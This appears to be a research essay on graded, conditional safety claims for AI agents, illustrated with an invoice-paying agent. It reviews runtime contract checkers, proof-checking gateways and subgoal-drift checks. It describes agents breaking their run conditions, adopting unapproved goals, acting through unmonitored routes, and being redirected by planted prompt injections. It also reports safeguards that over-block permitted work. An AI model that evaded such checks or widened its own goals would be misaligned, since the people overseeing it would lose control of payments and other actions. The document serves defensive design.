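On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's movement, whose software had worked on Ariane 4 and was reused almost unchanged.

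The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers left this conversion unprotected because they believed the number would stay well within range and wanted to limit the load on the computer. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

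The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The inquiry also found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and that outside reviewers had missed the assumption about range because there were so many documents. If the code had stated that assumption in a precondition of the kind Meyer proposed, the new team could have checked it against the new trajectory.

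If an integrator uses one model both to take actions and to check them, the check could fail as the backup did, because both copies of the model may share the same wrong assumption.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A microcontroller has a specified function, and its designers can list most of the ways it can fail. Nobody can write such a list for a model that handles invoices for one customer and writes software for another. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. Evidence that an AI model is safe comes largely from testing it after training, so its behavior is harder to predict when a condition changes.

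Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a model's safety case into pieces, because the stages of development affect one another. The same problem could arise if a provider and an integrator each write half a safety case. However, long-established safety cases analyse components as well as the whole system, so the objection seems to be to analysing only the components.

An agent's integrator may be one person, without the safety engineers and close supplier relationships that a carmaker has. An agent can also sometimes break the conditions it runs under, whereas a chip can't rewire the circuit that is supposed to stop it. Providers therefore need conditions that a small integrator can check quickly, backed where possible by software that the agent can't alter.

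### Graded claims

A provider that makes a single safety claim has to choose between conditions so strict that few customers meet them and conditions so loose that the evidence can't support the claim. It can instead make a graded claim, which covers several levels of authority, each with its own conditions and evidence. The provider then claims nothing about agents with more authority than the highest level allows.

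The table gives three grades for the invoice agent. The claim is still that the agent sends no money to a stranger without a person's consent.

| Grade | What the agent may do | Conditions | Evidence about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments | The agent's login cannot pay; an employee releases every payment | How often it drafts a payment to the wrong account, including from forged invoices |
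| 2 | Pay known suppliers | The earlier limits on payments, payees, network access, memory and run length; a gateway that requires a matched invoice; a daily limit of €20,000 | 300 clean runs of 30 minutes each, plus attacks on the gateway and the bank's hold |
| 3 | Pay known suppliers all day and keep notes for a month | The other Grade 2 limits; no permissions taken from notes; a weekly comparison with suppliers' statements | 300 clean simulated months |

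The limits are maximums, so a deployment that meets Grade 1 stays within the later grades too. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets of deployments that each grade covers, then

*A*₁ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₃

The wider sets usually come with weaker promises. At Grade 2, a faulty agent could misdirect at most €20,000 a day among approved accounts. At Grade 3, a false note could cause the same error every day until the weekly check, losing up to €100,000 over five working days. Without the weekly check, the loss could reach €400,000 in a month of 20 working days.

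An integrator at Grade 2 that turns off the hold on new payees has no claim until it restores the hold or removes the agent's ability to pay. Grade 1 does not apply, because the agent can still pay. An agent that can approve payees, browse the web or run commands is beyond Grade 3, however well it has performed so far.

Grades can be misused in the same way as autonomy levels if people quote the number without the conditions. A provider may also be tempted to add a popular top grade before it has the evidence. Grade 2 needs 150 hours of agent time for its 300 runs. Grade 3 needs 48,000 hours, if a month means 160 working hours, so many providers would sensibly stop at Grade 2.

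### Checking the conditions during a run

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, software that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. Its contracts refer only to facts that an ordinary program can test, such as which tool the agent is calling, the amount in a field, the number of calls so far, or whether a tool's result matches a pattern. A contract's assumption can refer to tool results and permissions, but only its guarantee can refer to the agent's own calls.

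Contracts can specify the order of actions. A rule that the invoice agent must match an invoice to a purchase order before it pays would look like this:

(¬*pay* U *match*) ∨ G ¬*pay*

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The formula requires that the agent either makes no payment until it has matched an invoice or never pays. It has a gap, because one match early in the session permits every later payment. A better contract would tie each payment to its own invoice number.

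ContrAgent treats each contract as two small state machines, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee, and advances both with every call. Suppose a contract requires approval before a refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, no later action could repair the violation, so ContrAgent blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. An integrator can also configure it to substitute a safer call or ask a person. If a contract requires a later action, such as sending a receipt after each payment, the agent may still comply, so ContrAgent sends it a reminder when the session ends and records a failure only if it still doesn't act.

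ContrAgent gives a broken assumption its own verdict and can withhold the input that broke it, but only if it can detect the failure. In the earlier refund example, it could detect a missing limit, but a limit wrongly set to €1,000 instead of €100 would probably look valid.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks in each of seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

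| Safeguard | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking on forbidden tasks | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

When the agent used a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's limits are useful for a conditional claim because they don't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

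The result depends on how complete the contracts are. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, and their contracts detected 75%. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to rules that the contracts didn't cover. In recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models, ContrAgent cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts used each task's list of legitimate recipients, which a real integrator would have to compile. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call. Some, for example, only distracted the agent from its job. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software ContrAgent is built on.

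### From an obeyed contract to a safe outcome

Ciliberto and colleagues demand more of the agent, which must prove mathematically before each tool call that the call keeps to the contract whatever the tool does in response. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. An agent booking travel on a budget of €2,000, for instance, must prove that a booking and any possible fees fit within the money left.

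The Airlock also refuses calls that can be proved safe only because the tool's description gives no outcome for them. Such a proof is trivial, since no described outcome could break the contract. The agent must therefore also prove that the description covers the call.

Even so, the proofs concern the Airlock's records, and an agent can obey a contract about records and still cause harm. Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two with this condition:

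ρ(*w*, *s*) ∧ *C*(*s*) ⟹ *Safe*(*w*)

Here *w* is the state of the world and *s* is the recorded state. If the record describes the world correctly (ρ) and satisfies the contract (*C*), the world must be safe. This can go wrong in several ways:

- **The record is wrong.** A payment service charges a fee that the Airlock never records, so the agent overspends while its records stay within budget.
- **The terms are inadequate.** A contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent can book a useless trip.
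- **The agent has another way to act.** It can reach the mailbox directly and delete messages while an approved tool is reading them.

Some assumptions always remain. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to list them before signing, and to prove each one, assign it to someone, reduce the risk of its failure, or openly accept that risk. Applied to the invoice agent, the list might include these entries:

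| Assumption | Treatment | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway rejects payments without a matched invoice | Proof, supported by tests | The gateway's developer |
| The bank holds payments to new accounts | Assigned responsibility | The bank |
| Employees read what they approve | Reduced risk: the company plants bad payments and counts how many they catch | The company |
| Known suppliers don't overcharge within the limits | Accepted risk | The company |

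Putting a name in the last column doesn't make the assumption true. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a promise to take responsibility if a service fails is no substitute for evidence that it works.

An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act. Ciliberto and colleagues leave to future work how often this would happen and whether the whole system is worth the resources it needs. Most integrators could use the list of assumptions long before they could use the proofs.

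### When the agent gives itself a new goal

During a long task, an agent often sets itself smaller goals that nobody has approved. Zhu and Wang treat each new goal as a request for permission. A person first approves a structured description of the whole task, including the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources, and duties such as a review. The agent must then submit the sequences of actions that its new goal could lead to. Separate software checks that

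*K*(new) ⊆ *K*(parent) ∩ *L*(remaining)

*K*(new) is the set of those sequences, and *K*(parent) is the set that the existing goal allows. *L*(remaining) is the set that the approved task still permits after what the agent has done so far. ∩ means the overlap of two sets. A new goal can therefore narrow the agent's options but not widen them.

The software also checks that the new goal uses no extra resources and drops no unfinished duty. Completing the new goal and any remaining work must satisfy the original goal, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The software does not rely on the agent's own explanation of the goal. If it can't reach a decision, it blocks the work.

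An agent that processes invoices might adopt the goal of renewing a document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. If the approved task contains only payments against matched invoices, no permitted sequence of actions includes a renewal, so the software would reject the goal before the agent acted on it.

Zhu and Wang also ran simpler checks on the 48 cases of drift that their own check had stopped. A list of permitted actions let 33 of the cases reach a forbidden outcome. A check on whole sequences prevented all of those outcomes but still let 11 cases through, mostly because the agent had claimed wider resources or relied on an outdated permission.

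They built the cases themselves. Their prototype accepts at most 256 possible action sequences per goal, each up to 64 actions long. Paying a batch of invoices might fit within those limits, but an open-ended programming task probably would not.

### What should trigger a new assessment?

A safety claim could lapse automatically when the deployment changes in certain ways, much as Zhu and Wang's software suspends an agent's work when the policy changes.

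| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | It may combine dangerously with the existing tools | Check all the tools together and repeat the tests |
| A removed approval step | Errors that a reviewer used to stop now take effect | Estimate the harm from the agent's attempts, or move to a grade that assumes no approval |
| Added memory | One error can affect many sessions | Test for as long as the agent keeps its notes |
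| A longer run | The agent goes beyond the tested number of actions and compactions | Test at the new length |
| A new model or summariser | The measured failure rates belong to the old one | Repeat the tests of the agent's behaviour |
| A new source of text, such as a mailbox open to the public | Strangers can now plant instructions | Repeat the prompt-injection tests |

An integrator may not notice that it has changed a setting the claim depends on. The machine that starts the agent could compare the current settings with the stated conditions before each run, and block the run if they differ. The agent must not be able to edit the settings or the stated conditions.

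Changes elsewhere can also affect a safety argument. If a bank changes who may submit payments, Ciliberto and colleagues' record of assumptions would show which arguments relied on the old rule and need review.

The provider can't see most of this, so the integrator has to report back. A useful report would include:

- the grade in use, and any planned change to a condition before it takes effect;
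- the number of runs, and the longest one in actions and compactions;
- blocked calls and failed assumptions, broken down by rule;
- the share of planted errors that approvers caught;
- any incident, with logs that the agent could not alter.

Integrators can report the routine figures without sharing customers' documents, though they may need to edit incident logs. In return, the provider should tell integrators promptly when an incident elsewhere weakens the claim.

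Results should be broken down by rule. Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to score recorded customer-service conversations, counting a task only if the agent completed it four times without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three fields tested. Almost all its successful conversations had broken one minor rule, which forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. A provider that saw only the total might have withdrawn a claim because of a formatting habit, or dismissed more serious violations along with the minor one.

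### Who would pay?

It makes sense for the provider to pay for tests whose results many customers can use. If an hour of agent time cost €2, the 48,000 hours for Grade 3 would cost €96,000, or €96 each if shared among 1,000 integrators. If each integrator ran the tests itself, they would spend €96 million in total.

The integrator has to pay for anything specific to its deployment, such as the gateway, the planted errors and the reviewers' time. In the earlier example, moving from Grade 1 to Grade 2 would cut review from 833 hours to 25, at five minutes per payment, because only the 300 payments to new payees would need checking. That saving could pay for a gateway. A company with 200 payments a year would spend only 17 hours on full review, so it should probably stay at Grade 1.

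Writing the contracts also takes skilled work, but companies can share some of it. Xiao and colleagues used the same contracts with different models that had the same tools. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common operations such as payments and bookings. A bank could write and test a payment module once for all its customers. Each customer would then only have to set its own limits and check that the module's conditions hold.
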